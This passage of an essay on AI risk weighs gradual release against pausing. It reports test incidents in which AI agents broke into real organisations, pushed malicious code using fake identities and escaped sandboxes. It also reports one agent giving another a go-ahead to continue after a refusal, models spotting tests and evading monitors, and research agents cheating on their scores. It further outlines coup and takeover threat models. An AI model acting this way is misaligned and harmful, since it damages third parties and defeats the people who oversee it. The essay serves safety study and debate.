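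The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise, and kept attacking it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model stopped when it concluded its target was real. Anthropic found a fourth case in August, then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

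At first, Anthropic saw these cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models' written reasoning mostly treated the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so much on what the models wrote. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. When they replayed the internal model's run, it usually carried on, so its original restraint may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

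Another case can't be blamed on a faulty set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model turned to a real software project after failing to get what it was looking for from a simulated network. It submitted malicious code and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The model continued even after learning that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, but the attempt failed. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. High ability therefore doesn't inevitably lead to this behaviour, though the Institute saw other models carry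 out similar attacks in simulations.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports another case, in which OpenAI models broke into a real website because it had the same name as a fictional company in their test. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says that in October, agents in another company's test probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff but reached no private data. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that the incidents after the Hugging Face one caused no significant damage.

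People disagree about what to conclude from this. The security expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the OpenAI agents had not really run amok. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* acknowledges that OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards and that models have cheated on tests for years, but still describes the incident as a misaligned AI going rogue. Platformer reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, considers the incident more than halfway to an AI takeover that would begin inside the AI company. She expects that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running there.

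The OpenAI case supports Karnofsky's assumption about cooperation. Within days, hundreds of agents with separate tasks found one another and worked towards an aim that nobody had given them. The case gives much less support to his assumption about motive, since the agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of trying to rule anyone, and OpenAI had asked them to hack something. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But METR and Redwood Research studied only one week of the agents' behaviour, and the extent of the breach of OpenAI's own systems was outside their remit. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of how far the breach went, which outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped to check.

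### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Misuse would remain a danger even if developers solved misalignment. Someone who wants to do harm could use a capable model that follows their instructions, either because its safeguards fail or because their copy has none.

The tests leave little doubt that models can carry out serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws. The Claude models needed only basic, well-known techniques to get in, and the first two victims Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. Many organisations are probably just as exposed, and until now a shortage of skilled attackers has partly protected them. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models like Mythos could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security.

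Developers can limit misuse by refusing dangerous requests and offering their strongest cyber models only to approved organisations. This works while few developers have such models, but OpenAI expects many other developers to have comparable models soon, including open-source ones.

The case for worrying about biology is more speculative. Amodei thinks biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity, but none of the 2026 incidents involved biology. A weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which a model can't supply by answering questions. But the danger doesn't require superintelligence, because human specialists already have most of the relevant knowledge, and a system that only matched them could give it to people who lack it. The damage would also be much harder to undo than damage from a cyberattack. A company can often rebuild its servers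 within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, and people would die in the meantime.

### Seizing power without soldiers or officials

Anyone who wants to seize control of a country has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the ministries running. Coups have often failed because too many of these people refused. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation, even in an established democracy.

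They describe three ways a coup might happen. A head of state or military commander could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons development until nobody could stop them. In all three cases, the AI does what the people seizing power want, so better methods of making AI obedient could make a coup easier.

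The first route requires far more automation than any state has today. Replacing an army would take huge numbers of drones or robots and the software to run them. Human-level AI could take over office work much sooner, including the surveillance and administration a new regime would depend on. Amodei worries that a fully automated drone army might carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse, and that AI could infer intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available data.

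Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that developers audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share access to their strongest systems, and that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Amodei wants courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. But the systems would have to judge what is legal, and teaching them to resist instructions could make them harder to correct.

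Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument that it is a risk rests on the history of ordinary coups and on reasoning about what AI could replace. The events at OpenAI provide a small piece of evidence about whether AI agents would refuse orders. One agent wrote that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as authorisation to continue. Other agents kept refusing. An army of such agents would not reliably obey a usurper or reliably refuse to.

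### Losing influence a little at a time

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need people. A government depends on citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and a company depends on workers to make what it sells. If AI does these things better and more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to do what people want.

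People could lose influence over society even if no AI system rebels. Each company that replaces its staff with AI, and each ministry that lets AI draft its decisions, may be making a sensible choice. But the effects could reinforce each other, because those who own the AI could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and then secure rules that favour still more automation. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent.

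States that depend on oil revenue give some idea of how this might work. Their governments rely less on taxpayers, and many are autocratic. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive if people build them before the money arrives. However, the comparison understates the problem, because human-level AI could make workers unnecessary, which oil did not do in Norway.

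Amodei thinks AI could bring very fast growth together with lasting job losses and extreme inequality. He proposes wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. If the losses prove large and permanent, he would add long-term income support, funded by AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains. These measures would protect people's incomes, but people who depend on state payments have little to bargain with if a later government cuts those payments. By Kulveit's argument, people therefore have a reason to secure such protections early, while employers and governments still need their work.

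There is little evidence of gradual disempowerment so far. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns that the gap in income and autonomy could grow between workers who direct AI agents and those the agents manage, and that established routes into professions may erode. These are predictions from a company that sells agents. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe suggests that the process would take many years. If superintelligence followed human-level AI within a year or two, gradual disempowerment would barely have begun, but a long pause at human level would give it much more time.

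### War and instability

Human-level AI could make war more likely before it makes any country safe. A government that expects a rival's AI to give it a decisive military advantage next year may prefer to fight now, or to sabotage the rival's data centres. The rival may have no believable way to promise that it won't use its advantage. Automated weapons might also leave leaders less time to think in a crisis.

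This could lead to war only if leaders believed that the advantage was near, large and otherwise unstoppable. Nuclear weapons limit the danger because a country that can destroy its attacker has less to fear from falling behind, at least until AI threatens those weapons. There is no direct evidence that AI has brought any two countries closer to war, but governments already treat leading models as strategic goods. In June 2026, the United States imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for national security reasons, as Kumari reports.

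Bostrom expects that if death rates change suddenly around the arrival of AGI, they are more likely to rise than fall, and a rough calculation supports this. About 62 million people die every year. A war or pandemic that killed six million people would raise that figure by about a tenth, and could do so within months. To lower it by a tenth, new treatments would have to save six million people a year, which would take far longer. Human-level AI could therefore cause harm before superintelligence arrives, while most of the medical benefit might come only afterwards.

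Bostrom also expects existential risk from powerful technologies other than AI to grow. He thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could reduce this risk by helping countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. On that view, stopping at human-level AI would leave people exposed to new weapons without the best defence against them, which would affect how long a delay is justified.

### Whether people could cope with human-level systems

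Supporters of widespread use of human-level AI have a good reply to much of this. Human experts can understand what a human-level system has done, its owner can withdraw it, and defenders can use it too.

Some withdrawals have already worked. The American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to both models, and Anthropic restored access only after the government lifted the controls. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, then encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. The companies or their partners controlled the computers these models ran on, but nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, have been published or stolen. Withdrawal also becomes harder as people rely more on a system. A chatbot can disappear for a fortnight without much harm, but a hospital or payment network that has replaced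 its staff with AI agents can't easily stop using them overnight.

Somebody also has to notice the problem in time. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July didn't know how significant the team's finding was. Anthropic's fourth incident, in January, went undetected until August. Better monitoring would help a good deal. OpenAI says the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic is less confident about its tools. Its live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, but a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

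AI helped cause the Hugging Face attack, but it also helped stop it. According to OpenAI, the company's security team detected and stopped the intrusion with the help of AI agents based on open-source models. The same skills also let a software company find and fix its own flaws before an attacker finds them. However, Hugging Face is an AI company with its own security staff. A small hospital may take months to install an existing fix, and an attacker needs only one opening. The argument that AI can also be used for defence is even weaker in biology, where a new threat can spread faster than people can make vaccines. It hardly applies to coups or a gradual loss of influence, because the people who control the AI may be the threat.

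### Public release and internal use

Criminals and terrorists can misuse a model only if they have access to it, so public release adds most to the danger of misuse. Gradual disempowerment also requires companies and governments to adopt AI on a large scale. Developers can reduce both dangers by releasing a model slowly, to fewer people or with stronger safeguards.

Models can be dangerous before they are released. All the 2026 break-ins happened during tests, and a rule that only delayed public release would not have prevented those that took place before it. Internal use outside of tests has also caused problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that the company gave to a limited number of its staff. The staff saw failures that existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access until it had added new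 safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* states that developing and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as models become more capable. The company stopped some training for two weeks to strengthen its security.

Harm from internal use can also outlast the model that caused it. Redwood Research argues that agents too weak to take over a company could still help their successors do so, for example by damaging its security systems or leaving a lasting foothold. Later models could exploit these weaknesses even if the original agents had no long-term plan.

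Keeping a human-level model private denies it to criminals, but it also leaves the company's leaders, or the officials who oversee them, with a workforce that nobody else has. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe such exclusive access as one of the conditions for a coup. Karnofsky adds in his Cold Takes essay that a world with few AIs may in many ways be more dangerous than one full of them, because a single misaligned system could copy itself with little competition for computers. Wider access would reduce both dangers but increase the risk of misuse.

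## What using human-level AI teaches, and where the lessons stop

Wider access to human-level AI would also show people how it behaves. OpenAI has long defended releasing weaker systems before stronger ones, partly so that people can learn from mistakes while they are still small. How much this helps depends on whether lessons from a human-level system still apply to a superhuman one.

### The case for gradual release

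A weak system's faults usually do limited damage, so developers can correct them before they build a stronger one. Other people can prepare too. A bank can repair its software before a better hacking model comes out, and a government can write rules for something its officials have used. Voters can judge from their own experience whether to believe the companies or their critics.

Some faults appear only in real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. Few testers would have anticipated that misunderstanding, but a developer who has seen it once can test every later model for it.

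Defences can also improve, as they did in 2026 after a restricted release. Anthropic held back the first Claude Mythos in April because, as Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos*, it would have given attackers unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. Cybersecurity firms got the model first to fix the most important programs. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic all year to secure Firefox, and Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead found that each round left fewer and subtler bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Even so, Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as much as Mythos 5.1 had. Early access can help defenders make software more secure, but they have to search again when a better model arrives.

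### OpenAI's policy from 2019 to now

In 2019, OpenAI at first released only a small version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the full version to produce deceptive or abusive text. OpenAI now regards that as "outsized caution" and blames its old belief that AGI would come as a sudden breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, disagrees. He argues that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already gradual release, which on his reading includes holding a model back for a while.

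In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the company's policy of deploying successively more powerful systems. The aim was to let people adjust while the stakes were fairly low, and to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". Altman distrusted plans made without experience because, he wrote, most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. He also wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its approach if deployment began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race.

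The original text, reposted as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, makes the stronger claim that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They expected an early arrival to make coordination easier and to leave less of a compute overhang, a stockpile of chips that makes progress abrupt once someone learns to use them. A slow takeoff would give researchers time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

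The argument about chips is weaker now because companies have bought them so quickly since 2023. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, its developers will have far more hardware to run it on than they would have had in 2023. The two halves of the claim can also conflict, because the investment that brings AGI sooner also pays for the computers that could make the takeoff fast. Altman himself expected the last stages to go quickly even after a slow start, and wrote that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical points.

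OpenAI still favours learning from use, but it now also aims to automate its own research. *Built for broad benefit* says the company expects that AI systems, working with its staff, may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. OpenAI thinks alignment research will need their help. It also wants an organisation that could coordinate a worldwide slowdown of frontier development when safety falls behind. *AI progress and recommendations* describes the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic, and suggests that experiments should inform whether the whole field slows down as systems approach recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's 2023 policy relied on a slow takeoff, which an automated researcher would make less likely, and the coordinated slowdown needed to compensate for that has not yet been arranged.

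### The gap between internal and public models

Gradual release teaches the public about the released model, but the developer may be using a stronger one internally. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, but Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company was already using an internal model stronger than Mythos 5.2. METR had also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2's underlying model that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Mowshowitz considers the internal and released models reasonably close in ability, so this gap may be small.

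Withholding models can widen the gap between the AI a company has and the AI the public knows. If the company keeps training, its internal systems improve while everyone else judges AI by the last model on sale. Sherburn's TasteVal results give a rough idea of how quickly that judgment could become outdated. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a public model six months behind would need four times as much computing to match the experts' results. Regulators who tried that model would underestimate how quickly the company could build a successor.

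The company would also learn less from internal use alone. OpenAI acknowledges that internal use reflects its own researchers' habits, so the findings may not carry over to other settings. A few thousand engineers won't ask a model for medical advice in forty languages, or try as hard as the public does to trick it. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks a future with no competition and only internal deployment is risky.

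Rules can make up for some of this without a release. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess and report catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). The article describes an analysis of public documents by researchers at the University of Oxford and the safety organisation SaferAI. They found that a named role at a developer can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is finished, but they found no named role for withdrawing it. OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic but reported some 30 minutes later, by which time agents can finish a good deal of work. People at Anthropic reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week.

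Releasing a model also risks misuse and lets rivals train their own models on its outputs, which can shorten the lead a careful developer might have used for safety work. A company could avoid some of these problems by keeping its models internal while telling the public what they can do and letting outside testers use them. That would inform governments, but it would not give hospitals or software companies practice using the models.

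### What a million uses can show

Even very wide use without a particular failure gives only a limited guarantee against it. If each use independently has a small chance p of the failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a million uses without the failure show, with 95% confidence, that p is at most about three in a million.

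A failure rate of three in a million still allows 300 failures a day in a system with 100 million daily uses. A failure that happens once in ten million uses has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first million, and even one would be too many if it were a successful attack on a power grid.

The uses are also not fully independent, because every copy of a model has the same faults. Suppose the million uses cover only a hundred kinds of task, and the model either always fails or never fails at a given kind. Testers then have a hundred observations instead of a million, so the upper limit rises to about 3% of kinds of task, and more uses of the same kinds would not lower it.

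The calculation holds only for the same system in the same conditions. For example, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to attack the company's infrastructure in ChatGPT's normal set-up than in the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in, so a limit calculated from ordinary chats could have been 100 times too low for those tests. A stronger successor is also a different system, and OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

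### A test with no second try

Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can safely reproduce the most important change in conditions, which is the shift from AI that is too weak to kill everyone to AI that could. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, they call these two periods "Before" and "After". Developers have to align a system Before, and the alignment then has to hold After. If it fails, nobody survives to correct it.

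They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. If Bob first served as mock dictator of a town and didn't abuse his power, that would reveal little about what he would do with an army, because he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job.

Developers might try to trick a weaker AI into thinking it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only systems that are easy enough to fool. An AI that has been told about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built it and understands it in detail. Researchers might instead study the AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but the prediction would depend on an untested theory of how its mind changes as it becomes superintelligent. Having several superintelligences police one another has the same problem, because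 that arrangement would also have to work the first time.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Newtonian mechanics as an example of a theory that failed outside its tested range. It made excellent predictions for centuries, but anyone who used it to send cargo to distant planets at close to the speed of light would have failed. The warnings were slight, such as a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and a regulator would have needed great confidence to forbid the launch because of them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, but only when they understand very well what they are building. They think AI researchers are nowhere near that level of understanding.

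The argument shows that no amount of testing on weaker systems can rule out betrayal by a stronger one, but not how likely betrayal is. Bob is a bad risk because people often want power and hide it, but an AI that really had the goals its developers intended would have no reason to change its behaviour when it could win. One commenter in the debate over the book observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Whether AI is more like Bob or the machine depends on how well alignment methods work. Lawfare's review lists this among the questions the book leaves open, along with what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

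### Whether small steps help

Barak answers, in the discussion under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that there will be many Bobs, each slightly more capable than the last and with slightly more responsibility, first as an intern, later as a manager and perhaps as a real mayor. He expects the tendency to act covertly to change gradually between models, and does not expect one model to develop hidden goals and then wait for a later generation to act on them. People should see increasingly large failures long before one could kill everyone, and some of the many copies from several companies would also be caught. He writes that if this ends badly, humanity will have "had many shots and missed them all".

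Yudkowsky replies that continuous progress doesn't remove the need to generalise from one side of the gap to the other. Another commenter shows how a smooth rise in ability could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act once the estimate reaches 23%. It does nothing for 22 days, then acts on day 23. If testers could make it overestimate its chance by five points, it would act on day 18, when its real chance was only 18%. They could then study a real attempt, if they managed to contain it.

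A related difficulty is that researchers may be able to study only AIs that are bad at hiding their intentions. This would happen if AIs above some level of ability could reliably hide them, while a takeover became possible only at a much higher level. The AIs that researchers could study might then differ from the others in exactly the respects that matter. One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about such scheming adds that observed misbehaviour would by default fall towards zero as models became more aware of their situation, which would look like progress.

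Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project agrees with Barak that progress will be fairly continuous, but expects it to be too fast for the warnings to help. He did not expect an AI to scheme against its developer, take over its data centre and then be caught. If he expected that to happen repeatedly, he wrote, he would think people had several chances to learn. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents partly resembled this scenario. It may reveal little about an AI that wants power, but it was the kind of large, visible failure, well short of catastrophe, that Barak predicted.

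Smaller steps are safer only if they reduce the total risk. If one large jump to superintelligence had a 20% chance of ending in disaster, ten steps with a 1% chance each would lower the total to just under 10%, but ten steps at 3% each would raise it to about 26%. The risk per step falls only if developers learn something from each system and have time to use it. Barak thinks AI will probably continue on its present trend rather than explode, which would leave that time. But if the automation loop produces a new generation every few weeks, developers may not finish examining one before the next arrives.

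He also accepts that companies might explain the failures away. Some critics think this is already happening, and that developers patch each fault without fixing its cause. One wants models to fail almost none of the safety tests within their present abilities before anyone builds stronger ones. Another warns that a falling failure rate can mislead. This is a weakness in the case for gradual release, because seeing a failure helps only if someone is willing to delay the next model because of it.

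### Models that recognise tests

Learning from observed behaviour also requires models to behave in tests roughly as they do elsewhere. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

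A model that considers this possibility may still dismiss it, or may behave the same either way, so the 96% figure is not evidence of deception. But the question doesn't occur to the model in only 4% of runs, which is too few for a good comparison. Good behaviour in this test therefore mainly shows how Mythos 5.2 acts when it thinks someone may be watching. Bob in the town is in the same situation, and the problem has arisen well before superintelligence.

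Anthropic tested whether the same model would escape a sandbox, a closed environment for agents. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios in it. The model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used them |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
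| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The result for Mythos 5 is easier to interpret, because a model that breaks the rules in 39% of scenarios has a serious fault even if it suspects a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence whether or not the model believes it is in a simulation.

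The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 could mean that Anthropic has largely corrected the fault, or that the model has become better at noticing when to be careful. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.2 voices more suspicion that it is being tested than other recent Claude models do, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested made newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

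### Better training or more suspicion

In Anthropic's Siren study, published in November, researchers built 26 sandboxes, each with an easily found flaw, and gave six models routine maintenance tasks in more than 1,700 scenarios. They counted misuse only when a model used outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of its task allowed. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that misuse fell from 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to between 0.6% and 1.6% for the four newest models. Over the same period, the share of scenarios in which models voiced suspicion rose from 29–36% to 43–67%. The researchers don't know whether this suspicion explains the drop in misuse.

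Suspicion that the models voiced can't explain most of the fall in misuse. For each new model, at least a third of the scenarios contained no voiced suspicion. Even if all the misuse had happened in those scenarios, the rate among them would be about 5% at most, far below Mythos 5's overall rate of 25.8%. Suspicion that the models didn't put into words might still explain most of the improvement.

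Researchers can use interpretability tools, which read some of a model's internal states, to look for signs that the model suspects a test but doesn't write this down. Anthropic used these tools and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

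Reasoning about what a test is looking for needn't make a model behave better. OpenAI found that models that often do this heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised its researchers. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models even though they gave the wrong absolute rates. Mythos 5.2's 3.1% is likewise best treated as good evidence that it is safer than Mythos 5, but poor evidence of how often it would break out in ordinary work. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) also points out that the Siren rates do not estimate everyday frequency.

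Siren also produced the kind of practical lesson that supporters of gradual release hope for. When the researchers described the sandbox to the models and gave them six rules, escapes fell by 68–96%. The newest models then escaped in at most about 2% of scenarios, though Mythos 5 still escaped in nearly a quarter.

Real use doesn't look artificial the way a test can, but people learn from it only if they notice the failures. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that noticing them is getting harder. In one experiment, AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, running without its safeguards, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models, even though it was less willing than they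 were to break out on its own initiative.

Reading a model's reasoning may not help for much longer either. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the previous best was about six. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected. Monitors still caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Barak's expectation that failures will become visible as they grow is therefore reasonable for today's models, which still struggle to hide long and elaborate plans, but less so for a superintelligence that could work out such a plan without writing it down.

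## Pausing at human level or stopping sooner

Lessons from a weak system apply only partly to a stronger one, so it matters which system researchers are studying when development slows down. Supporters of a pause at human level and supporters of an immediate stop disagree about when a month of delay would improve safety the most, and about whether anyone will still be able to stop later.

### The safety windfall

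Safety researchers today can study the predecessors of human-level AI and develop methods that seem likely to carry over, but they can't test those methods on a system that doesn't exist. Bostrom expects this to change abruptly once somebody builds AGI. Researchers could then run the system in a closed environment, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, and test oversight methods on the actual model. They could also use the system to work on its own safety problems. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

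The burst wouldn't last, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. Bostrom expects four stages after AGI becomes available.

| Safety progress | Likely length | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast | Weeks to months | Researchers can finally examine and change the system itself |
| Fast | About a year | The easiest problems are gone, but advanced AI tools help with the rest |
| About as fast as before AGI | Several years | A shortage of tractable problems cancels out the advantage of having the system |
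| Very slow | Indefinite | Only fundamental research and new kinds of AI design remain |

On these assumptions, most of the benefit of a pause comes in the first year or so, which is why a short pause is usually best in Bostrom's models. In some of them, it is best to hurry to AGI to reach the fast stages sooner, so his argument for pausing late also counts partly against pausing early.

Bostrom gives reasons for this sequence but no measurements. Experience with current models supports part of it. For example, researchers needed the models to find out that six written rules would prevent most sandbox escapes. But none of those models had reached human level. If every generation allows a little safety progress, researchers don't have to wait for human-level AI to make some. The burst of progress at human level would stand out from these earlier gains mainly if the new system could do much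 of the safety research itself.

### Whether AI can do the safety research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks developers should aim for one before they try to align a superintelligence. Building one can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify, and weaker systems probably would too. Even people who could align a superintelligence without an alignment MVP could do it faster with one.

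Without AI help on safety research, human researchers could become the bottleneck. AI would speed up the work that makes models more capable, while the work that makes them safe would still depend on a few people working at human speed. Carlsmith says in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that developers would then have to greatly restrain capabilities work or hope that alignment turns out to be easy.

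The plan could fail in several ways. Research at the level of the best human experts might not be enough, however much of it AI produced, or the company might not give it enough time, staff and computing power. The models might be scheming (secretly seeking power) and sabotage the research or hold back their best work. Even honest and able models might do poor work if developers had too few good examples to train them on, or couldn't tell good research from bad.

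Carlsmith spends longest on this last difficulty. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model gives in to a harmful request, and anyone can check whether it has moved. Most experimental science is less clear-cut, but new experiments expose old mistakes, and people have a good record of judging it. Conceptual research has neither kind of check. To decide whether an overall safety plan makes sense, people mostly have to think and argue, which philosophers have done for a long time without agreeing.

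Much alignment research is experimental, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. The automated researchers could then help with the conceptual part by testing ways to judge it, such as studying a model's internal workings to learn when people can trust its conclusions. This order works only if developers can build an alignment MVP without first making conceptual breakthroughs that no experiment can check. Carlsmith thinks they probably can, but he isn't sure.

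Scheming would make all of this harder. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming, and he hoped that the first models able to automate most research would resemble them. Developers could also use systems without long-term goals. As a last resort, they could use work from models that might be scheming and check every result thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this last option frightening and would first look for another plan, such as holding back capabilities. He would accept relying on such models only for a short time.

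Carlsmith writes that trying to do a huge amount of automated research in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous, and that extra time would be extremely valuable even with such research. This supports a late pause, because a month of delay allows far more research when thousands of AI copies are working through it. But this holds only if the company assigns those copies to safety rather than to building their successor.

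### What AI agents have done so far

Researchers have begun to test this idea on models below human level. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment on how well a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong model for an AI smarter than them. A training method scores 0% if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 100% if it does as well as it could. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached 23%. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five more days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 97%. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

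The comparison favors the agents because they worked a total of 800 hours, while two people working around the clock for seven days would have managed only 336. The agents developed their methods on chat tasks, and the methods did not always work on other tasks. The best one scored 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, while the second-best made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. That was a single early trial with a simple scoring method, so it doesn't rule out the approach working at full scale.

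Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it had the strong model ignore the teacher and choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether a piece of code worked, but ran the code instead. The researchers caught both tricks and disqualified the results.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents the broader task of correcting ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method to correct it in a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip and was not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks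 but not the test questions. The researchers kept one further benchmark secret and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

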